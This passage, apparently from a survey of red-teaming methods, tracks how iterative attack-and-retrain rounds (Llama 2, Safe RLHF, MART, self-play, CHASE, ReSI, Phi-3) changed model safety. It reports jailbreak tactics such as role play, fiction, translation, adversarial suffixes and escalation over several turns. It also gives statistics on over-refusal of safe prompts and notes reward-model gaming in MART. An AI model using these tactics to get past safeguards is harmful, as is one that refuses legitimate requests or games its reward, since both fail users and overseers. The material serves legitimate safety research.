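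Meta used the growing data to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the earlier versions, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and Meta trained the next version on the selected answers. Meta later added a reinforcement learning stage. It trained the smaller chatbots on answers from the largest one.

Up to V3, each version was trained only on selected answers from the version immediately before it, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. V3 was better overall, but people who read its output noticed that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though they give no figures.

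Meta did not establish the cause. One likely explanation is that a skill that appeared slightly less often in V2's answers, or that the reward model scored too low, became rarer still in the data for V3. Including answers from V1 would have restored that skill. The small experiment by Wolf and colleagues also supported pooling data from all iterations.

A model could lose its resistance to an old attack in the same way. Replaying old attacks would detect that loss, but it would not have detected the loss of rhyme, because nobody had attacked the model's poetry.

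### How successful tactics changed

The 350 red-teamers included Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. They worked in small teams, each responsible for one kind of risk or technique, and rated the risk of every conversation on a five-point scale. Meta analysed the results after each exercise and used them to fine-tune the chatbot and train the reward models. The exercises continued over several months, and Meta ran new ones as it released new models internally.

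The red-teamers described three stages in the models' failures. Early models tended to give harmful content without any sign that it was a problem. Slightly later ones often said the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway. The latest models no longer did this. Training seems to have taught the models to express disapproval before it taught them to refuse.

Distracting early models with unusual or very specific requirements worked well, especially asking for a song, story or poem. So did placing the harmful request in positive, uplifting language. The success of these tactics suggests that the early models had learned to refuse requests that looked harmful on the surface. Touvron and colleagues say they used such observations to improve the model, but they do not report how often either tactic worked before or after.

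### More safety data and more false refusals

Meta measured the effect of safety data by training six versions of the chatbot. All of them used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, while the number of safety examples ranged from none to the full set of about 100,000. More safety data raised the average safety score and removed many of the worst responses, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models.

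False refusals increased as Meta added safety data, even though the average helpfulness score stayed steady. On ordinary prompts they rose from one to eight, a rate of only 0.05%. Meta also wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of sweet. On these, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%.

An outside test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), found a larger problem. The researchers wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts, and tested the largest Llama 2 chatbot with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

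| Model | Safe questions refused outright | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B without a safety prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Removing the system prompt eliminated more than half of Llama 2's outright refusals, so the training data were not the only cause. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism. Even without it, the chatbot refused outright to answer 60% of the questions that used violent or criminal words in a safe context such as sport or a video game. Mistral 7B almost never refused safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones.

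Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words. This differs from overfitting to one model's quirks. The safety data taught the chatbot to associate certain words with refusal instead of teaching it which requests were dangerous. The edited pairs in the hate-speech rounds of 2020 addressed the same weakness by changing an entry's meaning while keeping most of its words.

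The trade-off persisted in later models. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), models that refused fewer safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused only 5.4% of 340 safe prompts, but just 84% of the unsafe ones. The test was different from *XSTest*, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable.

### Successful attacks per hour

Meta's first measure of progress was the number of successful attacks per person per hour, which it called γ (gamma):

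γ = prompts that drew a violating response / (number of people × hours worked)

Touvron and colleagues measure robustness with γ, the average number of successful attacks one person finds per hour, so a higher value means a weaker model. For the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The average time one person needed to find a successful attack rose from 33 minutes to 133. At the later rate, someone would still find three or four in an eight-hour day.

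The second measure was a test that replayed successful attacks from earlier exercises against each new release candidate. On average, the candidates resisted 90% of these attacks.

Both results suggest real progress, but Meta did not publish:

- the number of exercises, or the hours, people and attacks in each
- γ for the rounds between the first and last figures, or for the larger chatbots
- the share of attempts that succeeded in each exercise
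- replay results for individual candidates, or how many times it replayed each attack
- the attacks themselves or the preference data.

The calculations below use invented figures and do not come from Meta. They show how much the interpretation depends on the missing information.

Chance matters most when an exercise is short. Suppose the first and last exercises each took 20 hours of work in total. Rates of 1.8 and 0.45 successful attacks per hour would then mean 36 and 9 successes. If successes occurred independently, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1.3 to 2.5 for the first rate and 0.2 to 0.9 for the second. The model would almost certainly have improved, but the true reduction could be between twofold and eightfold. With 350 hours of work in each exercise, that range would narrow to between 3.4-fold and 4.8-fold.

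A writer who finds a trick that works will probably use it again, so real successes are not independent, and the true uncertainty would be greater than these figures show.

A change in who writes the attacks could produce the same fall, even with the same model. Suppose skilled writers find 3 successful attacks an hour and beginners find 0.3. The table shows two groups of 18 people attacking the same checkpoint.

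| Group (invented data) | Skilled writers | Beginners | Successes per hour, whole group | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exercise | 10 | 8 | 32.4 | 1.8 |
| Last exercise | 1 | 17 | 8.1 | 0.45 |

Such a large change in the group is unlikely, but a smaller one would still matter. With five skilled writers, γ would be 1.05. If instead the same people returned for every exercise and improved with practice, as Xu and colleagues found writers did, the fall in γ would understate the model's progress.

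The time writers spend on each attempt also affects γ. Writers who make 12 attempts an hour and succeed with 15% of them have a γ of 1.8. If they switch to conversations that take four times as long and still succeed 15% of the time, γ falls to 0.45. This could happen without any improvement in the model, for instance if the organizers asked for longer conversations. But writers might also have switched because short attacks no longer worked, in which case the extra time results from the model's improvement. Publishing attempts per hour and the reason for any change would help to distinguish these cases.

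Redwood Research's blind comparison of its four filters avoided most of these problems and found a twofold increase in the time per success. The evidence for Meta's fourfold increase is weaker because nothing indicates that Meta compared its models in this way.

### Why old attacks can fail on an unchanged model

A chatbot usually gives varied answers to the same prompt, so an attack can succeed once and fail the next time. An attack that works on 30% of samples will fail in 70% of single replays even if the developer has changed nothing. Replay tests are especially sensitive to this variation because they include only attacks that succeeded the first time, some by luck.

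In the invented example below, writers try 1,300 attacks once each. They then replay the successful ones once against exactly the same checkpoint.

| Chance that the attack works on each try (invented data) | Attacks tried | Successes recorded | Successes on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| All attacks | 1,300 | 270 | 117 |

The replay makes the model appear to have learned to resist 153 of the 270 attacks, or 57%, although the model has not changed. In general, if p is an attack's chance of success on each try, the expected success rate on replay is the average of p² divided by the average of p, with both averages taken over all the attacks that writers tried.

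An unchanged model would reach Meta's 90% only if the recorded attacks succeeded on replay an average of 10% of the time. That seems too low for attacks that skilled people had found by hand, so chance probably does not explain the whole result, though it could explain a good part of it. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled a Llama 2 chat model, and their results suggest that many requests draw a violating response only occasionally.

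Replaying each attack several times on both the old and new checkpoints solves this problem. If the old checkpoint in the example resisted 57% of the attacks and the new one resisted 90%, the success rate would have fallen from 43% to 10%, a reduction of about three-quarters. Replaying the attacks only on the new checkpoint would make the reduction look like nine-tenths.

Meta had also used data from the exercises for training, so the replay probably included attacks the new model had trained on. An average of 90% could also hide a bad release, since two candidates that resisted every attack and one that resisted 70% of them would average 90%.

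Neither measure includes false refusals. A chatbot that refused every request would have a γ of zero and a perfect replay score.

### Attacks from outside the programme

Meta's final comparison with other chatbots used about 2,000 fixed adversarial prompts. Llama 2's violation rate was comparable to or lower than the others', though Touvron and colleagues caution that the test's content standards were likely to favour their own models. Attacks designed by other people are a better test of whether the fixes generalise.

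*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, including the three released Llama 2 chatbots. The text part of the test contains 400 harmful tasks: 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests with supporting material such as a profile of a person to deceive, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

For the human-written attacks, the researchers inserted each request into a fixed set of templates that had circulated online. Two other methods, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the target's answers. GCG adds a string of text to the request and adjusts that string piece by piece. It uses the target's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to work out which changes make compliance more likely.

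The table gives attack success rates for the smallest Llama 2 chatbot. For comparison, the last column gives the rates for Vicuna 7B, a chatbot that other researchers built on the same Llama 2 base model.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B: all 400 tasks | Self-contained | With supporting material | Copyright | Vicuna 7B: all 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
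| Human-written templates | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 5.5% | 25.0% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| GCG | 32.5% | 34.5% | 58.0% | 3.0% | 65.5% |

Copyright tasks lower the overall rates because they count as successes only if the model reproduces the protected text. Without them, GCG would succeed about 42% of the time and the human-written templates about 1%.

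The templates worked no better than plain requests, while GCG succeeded about 40 times as often. Meta's rounds may have overfitted the model to human attackers. People write readable prompts, and a model trained on those may learn little about strings of text that no person would think of.

But GCG could also use the model's weights to guide its search, an advantage Meta's writers lacked. PAIR and TAP are closer to a human attacker because they use only the model's answers. They succeeded about 12 times as often as the templates, so access to the weights can't be the whole explanation.

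However, PAIR and TAP adapted to Llama 2, while the templates were fixed and people had written most of them to break other chatbots. The comparison is therefore partly between adaptive and fixed attacks, and it provides little evidence of what a person could achieve by responding to the model's answers. Meta's γ of 0.45 indicates that people who did so could still break the 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

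Another version of GCG attacks a model without using its weights. Mazeika and colleagues optimized strings against the two smaller Llama 2 chatbots and two versions of Vicuna, then used them on the largest Llama 2 chatbot. The strings succeeded on 22.1% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% when GCG could use the largest model's own weights. The attack thus kept more than half of its success rate without the target's weights, although it did use those of closely related models. But Meta publishes Llama's weights, so real attackers have them too.

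The comparison with Vicuna suggests that Llama 2's safety training helped against every type of attack, but unevenly. Attack success rates were lower against Llama 2 than against Vicuna by 98% for the human-written templates, about 82% for PAIR and TAP, and 50% for GCG, whose prompts least resemble human writing. The two chatbots differed in much more than red-teaming, so this was not a controlled experiment.

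Mazeika and colleagues also found the reverse pattern. They trained a model against GCG attacks that they kept updating during training, and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without that training. GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time on the new model and 69.5% on Zephyr. The rates were 48.0% and 58.8% for PAIR, 60.8% and 66.5% for TAP, and 13.6% and 66.0% for the human-written templates. The training therefore also protected against the templates, but did little against PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request in fluent language.

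These results support the view that models overfit to the kind of attack in their training data. It is uncertain how far this overfitting explains Llama 2's weakness to GCG, because nobody has compared versions of Llama 2 with and without Meta's red-team rounds. More rounds with the same kind of writer would probably not have removed the weakness, since those writers had no way to search for the strings that GCG finds.

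### Safe RLHF's three rounds

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started with Alpaca-7B, a chatbot trained to follow instructions but given no specific safety training. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round continued from the previous round's model, whereas Meta returned to the base model for each new version.

In each round, the current model generated three to six responses to every prompt. Crowdworkers ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model. They used the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, which scores unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below zero.

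They then trained the chatbot to earn the highest average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. In effect, the training minimizes

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost − limit)

The weight λ (lambda) rises during training when the average cost is above the limit, so that safety counts for more, and falls once the responses are safe enough. In the first round, the researchers compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed ones. Very high or low fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones improved both, but less than the adjustable weight did.

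Four kinds of prompt went into the training mix:

1. prompts unrelated to safety
2. safety prompts that the current model already handled well
3. safety prompts that it still handled badly
4. new prompts from red-teaming.

The first round used mainly public collections, including Anthropic's 38,961 attacks. As training progressed, the model learned to handle most of these attacks. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that revealed new weaknesses. These prompts made up only a small part of the total.

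Dai and colleagues sorted their successful attacks into four types. In the first, the model gave harmful information while refusing or criticizing the request, as Meta's intermediate models had done. The researchers regard this as a stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. The second type used role play or an imagined situation, and the third asked the model to explain the advantages of something harmful. In the fourth, the attacker demanded a particular format or wording, or hid a harmful instruction among several others. The last three types exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions.

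The paper prints five of these attacks, each with a safe response from Beaver-v3. Four had worked on Beaver-v1 and one on Beaver-v2. The examples illustrate the repairs but cannot show how common each weakness was or whether a reworded attack would have worked on Beaver-v3.

On the researchers' test prompts, people judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The paper shows the rates for Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 only in a chart. It describes a clear move toward safer responses in the first round and a further decline in harmful responses in the second. In the third round, the model mostly became more helpful while staying about as safe, because it already met the safety limit and λ put less weight on further safety gains.

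The model became safer without becoming less helpful. Human judges' ratings imply that they would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. However, the researchers did not report false refusals separately.

Safe RLHF credits red-teaming with making the later models safer, but the upper limit on average cost also changed, from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third. Each round had its own cost model, so the scales may not match exactly, but the tighter limit alone could have made the responses safer. The experiment did not include a second round without the red-team prompts, so it does not show how much they added.

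Recognizing violations also became harder. The first round's cost model correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third. The test responses differed in each round, and the later sets probably contained more borderline cases, such as refusals that included harmful details.

The test prompts came from three sources: questions that the researchers wrote for the 14 harm categories, public prompts that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts put Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 at a disadvantage because the researchers had written them to attack those two models. The paper does not report any red-teaming of Beaver-v3, so its 2.45% is a rate on fixed prompts and does not measure how well it would resist someone who adapted to it. Every test conversation was a single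 question and answer, while Meta's tests had found that longer conversations were more likely to draw violations.

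## 2022 to 2026: Models take over the writing of attacks

Red-teaming rounds with human writers are slow. Meta's exercises for Llama 2 went on for months, and even a weekly cycle leaves each new checkpoint untested for days. The work is also tiring for the writers and can be distressing. A language model can write thousands of attacks, and a developer can run it against each new checkpoint as soon as training ends.

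In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot using its own underlying language model, which they asked for questions that might open a conversation. A classifier trained on conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected in 2020 judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Of the 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, giving more than 18,000 successful attacks.

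The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the attacker better at drawing offensive replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

With a stronger penalty, the attacking model's questions were about as varied and as successful as those in the human-written dataset. But people's questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for any version of the attacking model. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different faults and complement each other. They did not retrain the chatbot, so they completed only the first half of a red-teaming round.

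### Why attackers narrow, and how to keep them varied

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker model for its average success, not for the variety of its attacks. Suppose three kinds of attack work 45%, 40% and 30% of the time (invented figures). The model gets the highest average by using the first kind every time. Human writers also reuse a template that works, but a large group is unlikely to all settle on the same one.

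If an attacker found only one kind of fault, retraining the target model on its attacks between rounds would fix that fault and sharply lower the attacker's success rate, but leave the model's other faults in place.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed what the attacker learns to do. Instead of looking for the single best attack, it learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. In the invented example, it would use the three kinds 39%, 35% and 26% of the time. The reward in their method is roughly

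(harmfulness of the response)^(1/β) × (naturalness of the attack)^(1/γ)

The settings β and γ control how strongly the attacker favours the highest scores. If β were 0.1 and the three kinds of attack were equally natural, the shares would become 75%, 23% and 1%, and the attacks would be much less varied.

These settings proved hard to balance, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every first-stage attack that passed minimum scores for both harmfulness and naturalness, then trained the original attacking model on these attacks equally. The second stage took less than 5% of the total training time.

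They also tested whether training on varied attacks helps the defence. They trained a model to refuse these attacks, and it resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning better than models trained on those attackers' own output did. It did not get worse at other tasks. But the other attackers were similar and also learned by seeking toxic responses, so the result is weaker evidence about human attackers or other search methods.

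OpenAI's multi-step method, also from 2024, had the attacker write a series of attacks and rewarded it for each one that succeeded in a different way from those before it.

An attacker model can sometimes produce more varied attacks without retraining. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker invented identities, such as a student or a doctor, and short descriptions of possible tactics. Their method builds on TAP, one of the automated attacks in *HarmBench*. When Llama 3.3 attacked one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the share of 50 harmful goals achieved rose from 58% to 97%, and successful attacks per goal rose from 0.7 to 3.0.

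The new version also sent 90 queries per goal instead of 56, which by itself would raise the success rate. But the descriptions of tactics alone accounted for 35 of the 40 points, while the identities mainly increased the number of successful attacks. Morasso and colleagues then retrained models on the attacks and found that the retrained models resisted further attacks from the same system. Like a replay test, this is weak evidence that the models would resist other attackers.

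### One round of MART

*MART*, from Meta and the University of Illinois, added a step that Perez and colleagues had left out: it retrained the target after each round of attacks, then attacked it again. The attacker and the target both started as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 3,900 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no specific safety training. People wrote about 2,400 attacks at the beginning, and models did all the writing after that. Roughly 700 of the human-written attacks became a test set. The attacker was trained on the rest to read one attack and write another on the same subject in the same style.

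A full round went as follows.

1. The attacker read the successful attacks from the previous round and wrote new ones like them.
2. The target answered each new attack.
3. Two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the answer scored low for safety, the attack went into the attacker's training data, paired with the older attack it had imitated.
5. If the answer scored high for both safety and helpfulness, it went into the target's training data.
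6. The researchers retrained both models and began the next round.

The researchers therefore trained the attacker on attacks that worked, and the target on attacks it had already handled well. Most human programmes instead train the target on its failures. Training on successes saves the cost of having people write better answers, but it supplies few examples for the attacks that the target handles worst. The researchers got more usable answers by putting a safety instruction before each attack in the first round and by sampling several answers to each attack in the last.

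The table gives violation rates as judged by the safety reward model. Anthropic's attacks come from its 2022 red-team data.

| | Original target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written test attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new attacks | not reported | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

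The paper's main result is an 84.7% reduction in violations, from 31.4% to 4.8%. The reward model used to measure this reduction had also been used to select the training data. When human annotators judged answers on the same test, violations fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of just over half. The reward model had found more violations than people did before the training and fewer afterwards. One likely reason is that the target model had learned to produce answers that the reward model scored as safe, whether or not people agreed.

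The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round and then fell. Once it was near 10%, there was too little new training data for another useful round. By comparison, people found violations in only 4.2% of Llama 2's answers on the same test, so the target was not yet especially safe. *MART* suggests bringing in other attack methods or people at that point.

Retraining the attacker helped. An attacker that only saw examples of attacks and never learned from its successes drew the fewest violations and improved the target's safety the least. GCG's computer-optimized strings were the strongest attack in the first round but lost much of their effect after the target was retrained once. They look so unlike normal writing that the target could easily learn to recognize them.

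To check helpfulness, the researchers scored answers to 480 ordinary questions. The scores were 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. Scores on a public test of 805 instructions barely changed. Neither test consisted of harmless requests that look dangerous, which Llama 2 had refused far too often, so the tests could have missed an increase in false refusals.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

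In *MART*, each model stays fixed while the researchers collect data from it. Online self-play removes this delay by updating both sides continuously, so each round is a single training step. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrote a harmful or harmless request, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judged the result.

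The attacker scored when the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request, so refusing everything was a losing strategy. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters continued to answer about 96% of the safe questions in *XSTest*.

Liu and colleagues also trained each side alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. When the defender learned to stop one tactic, the attacker had a reason to try another.

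A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfect against that set but did less well elsewhere. The table compares it with a defender trained through self-play. Both used the 14-billion-parameter model and also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Attack success rate | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildJailbreak*, disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
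| *WildGuard*, disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| *HarmBench*, disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attacks that had circulated online | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play helped most on *WildJailbreak*, which also supplied the plain requests that the attacker rewrote during training. Self-play made no difference on the attacks that had circulated online, most of which people had written. The benefit seems real but depends on how closely the test resembles the self-play training.

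Self-play does not guarantee variety either. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even when its single opponent was also learning.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if self-play reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, every answer the defender gives is safe. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

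The proof assumes an attacker that can find any prompt, and "safe" means only that the judge scores the answer at least zero. Real training may also stop well short of equilibrium. During self-play, the 14-billion-parameter model practised only on single messages. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded against it 76% of the time before self-play and still 66% of the time afterwards.

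### Three iterations of CHASE

*CHASE* (June 2026) has an attacker and a defender take turns, as in *MART*, but trains the attacker by reinforcement learning and gives it no examples of attacks. The attacker's reward multiplies two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for how well that answer serves the original harmful request. Without the second score, the attacker could earn a high reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one that the defender would answer.

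The defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, complied with every harvested attack. All its responses to a given attack therefore earned the same low score, which left reinforcement learning little basis for favoring one over another. Training still raised its refusal rate on these attacks from zero to 48%. The researchers then sampled many responses to each attack, kept the best refusal and trained the model to imitate it, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in. If none of the sampled responses was a refusal, another model wrote one.

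They tested the defender with five kinds of attack that neither side had trained on. PAIR and TAP repeatedly rewrite a request, AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation, PAP uses techniques of persuasion, and the fifth translates requests into less common languages. A refusal scores zero. Any other response scores

(convincingness + specificity − 2) / 8

where both ratings run from 1 to 5, so the most harmful response scores 1. The rows for single families below average the results from two sets of 100 harmful requests.

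| Attack family | Original model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The mean fell by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047. Smaller drops are expected when less harm remains, but the proportional reductions also shrank, from 43% to 40% to 29%. The paper describes this as convergence. Three reductions are too few to show where the curve would level off, or whether a different attacker would make it fall again.

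The order of the four methods that rewrite requests in English hardly changed after the first iteration. PAIR was always the hardest to stop and AutoDAN the easiest. Translation began as by far the least harmful family, but it became slightly more harmful after the first iteration and never returned to its original level. The paper attributes the initial rise to a slight weakening of the model's safety training in other languages. By the third iteration, translation was about as harmful as TAP and PAP, because those two had become less harmful.

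A further experiment in *CHASE* gives some of the clearest evidence of overfitting in this literature. It repeated the first iteration with the same defender and training procedure, but replaced the *CHASE* attacker's output with attacks from PAIR. The new defender cut PAIR's score by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other. It cut the scores of TAP, AutoDAN and PAP by only 8% to 26%, apart from one score that rose slightly, while the *CHASE* defender cut them by 46% to 75%.

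Rounds with human writers could not allow such a clean comparison. Bartolo and colleagues had varied the target that people attacked, but nobody could change the writers' habits while keeping everything else the same.

The broader protection made the *CHASE* defender less useful. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of the safe questions in *XSTest*, and 8% of those that mentioned violence in a harmless setting such as a game or a story. Liu and colleagues had found that the same base model answered 92% of the safe questions, though they used a different judge. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation marked out of 10, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

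The attacker had been most successful with fiction and role play, so the defender learned to treat such prompts as suspect in general. *CHASE* presents this as a reasonable tradeoff because so many real attacks use fiction, but it may be a poor one for people who use the model to write fiction. The paper measures this side effect only for the first iteration, and further training against the same attacker may have increased it in the later two.

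### Accepting or rejecting each update

A loop can avoid such losses by rejecting updates that cause them, as *Hatemoji* did in 2021. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, extended the idea to language models and automated most of the decisions.

At the start of each round, up to three automated systems attack the current checkpoint. The researchers collect these attacks afresh every time, so they can include weaknesses that an earlier fix introduced. A language model then acts as the researcher. It tries combinations of attack data and training methods in small experiments, runs the most promising ones at full scale and adjusts them when they fail. A new checkpoint replaces the old one only if it meets three conditions:

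- attacks succeed less often than against the current checkpoint
- it answers almost as many harmless requests as the original model did
- it follows instructions almost as well as the original model did.

Comparing each checkpoint with the original model catches small losses that accumulate over several rounds. If the test instead allowed a loss of one percentage point relative to the previous checkpoint, a model could lose five points over five rounds and still pass every test.

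Zheng and colleagues applied the method to four models. The table shows each model before the first round and after all its accepted rounds. The attacks used for training did not include X-Teaming.

| Model | Accepted rounds | *WildJailbreak* attack success | X-Teaming attack success | Safe *XSTest* questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
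| Ministral 3 | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

For comparison, X-Teaming succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 85% against Claude Opus 5. Training on single messages had done little against X-Teaming in the self-play experiment by Liu and colleagues, so these are large improvements. Two of the models also became more willing to answer safe questions.

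The same study compared its results with those of MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together by a fixed procedure. MAGIC reduced X-Teaming's success rate just as far on Qwen, to 17.0%, but barely reduced it on DeepSeek, where the rate was still 97.5%. A self-play method that works well on one model can therefore fail on another, which is a reason to test several methods on each checkpoint.

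*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the same laboratory built with this process. The developers first altered Safin-1 so that much of its dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking sat in separate parts, which they delete before release. They then trained the complete model but attacked and tested the version without those parts, because users would get that version.

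X-Teaming's success rate fell from 64.8% on Safin-1 to 32.1%. The success rate of H-CoT, an attack that inserts false reasoning to mislead the model, fell from 82% to 14%. The developers did not train the model on H-CoT attacks, but they used examples of them to choose between checkpoints, so X-Teaming is the fairer test of unfamiliar attacks.

Safety training reduced the share of safe questions the model answered by 8.4 points, from 95.2% for the altered model it started from to 86.8%. Compared with Safin-1, which answered 88.4%, the drop is only 1.6 points. The training also reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, from 92.6% to 87.1%. An acceptance test with a fixed tolerance limits such losses on the examples it uses, but a larger test can still reveal further losses.

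*Safin-1.5* appears to have needed only one accepted round, so it provides little evidence on whether collecting new attacks each round catches the faults that earlier fixes create. Testing that would take a longer series of rounds.

### What it means when a loop stops

Human red-teaming programmes usually end when money or time runs out or the release date arrives, whereas automated ones can continue until they stop making progress.

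*MART* slowed because its attacker found too few successful attacks. In *CHASE*, the attacker kept succeeding, but the answers it obtained became less and less useful. In *ReSI*, the loop stopped for all four models when no candidate passed the acceptance test. X-Teaming still succeeded against DeepSeek more than a third of the time at that point, so weaknesses remained, but the loop could no longer find improvements with its own attackers, training methods and acceptance test.

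Convergence in these experiments therefore applies to a particular attacker and defender, and a new kind of attacker can start the process again. There was a hint of this in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues in 2021, where the gains did not extend to unfamiliar passages. But human writers worked too slowly and varied too much for anyone to repeat such a test with many kinds of attack.

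Automation also leaves gaps that more iterations may not close. The attacker and the judge are both language models, so they may miss the same harms. Most of these loops also use single-message attacks. In 2024, researchers found that human attackers using long conversations could beat defences that had held up well against automated attacks.

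## 2024 to 2026: Rounds on release candidates at AI developers

Between 2024 and 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each described how they attack their release candidates, the checkpoints a company will ship if they pass the final tests. This testing usually has a launch date to meet, whereas most of the automated loops ran on models that nobody was about to release. In the same years, models began to read their users' email, operate browsers and run software, so testers had to look for harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

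### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle used in their safety training. The training team prepared safety data, trained several candidate models on different mixtures of it, and used benchmarks to choose which to pass to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group independent of the training team. The red team attacked those candidates and reported their weaknesses. The training team then prepared new data to address them, and the cycle began again.

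The red team imitated attackers who simply ask for harmful content and attackers who use basic encodings and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The team tried both approaches in single messages and in conversations. GPT-4 conducted the simpler conversations, while people conducted the more skilled ones, for example by starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually.

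The new data were either examples for the model to imitate or preference pairs, depending on which worked better. Microsoft mixed them with ordinary training data and public safety datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. It improved the public datasets partly by having GPT-4 write new responses. This deals with part of the ageing problem in preference data, because it keeps the old attacks but replaces the old chatbots' answers.

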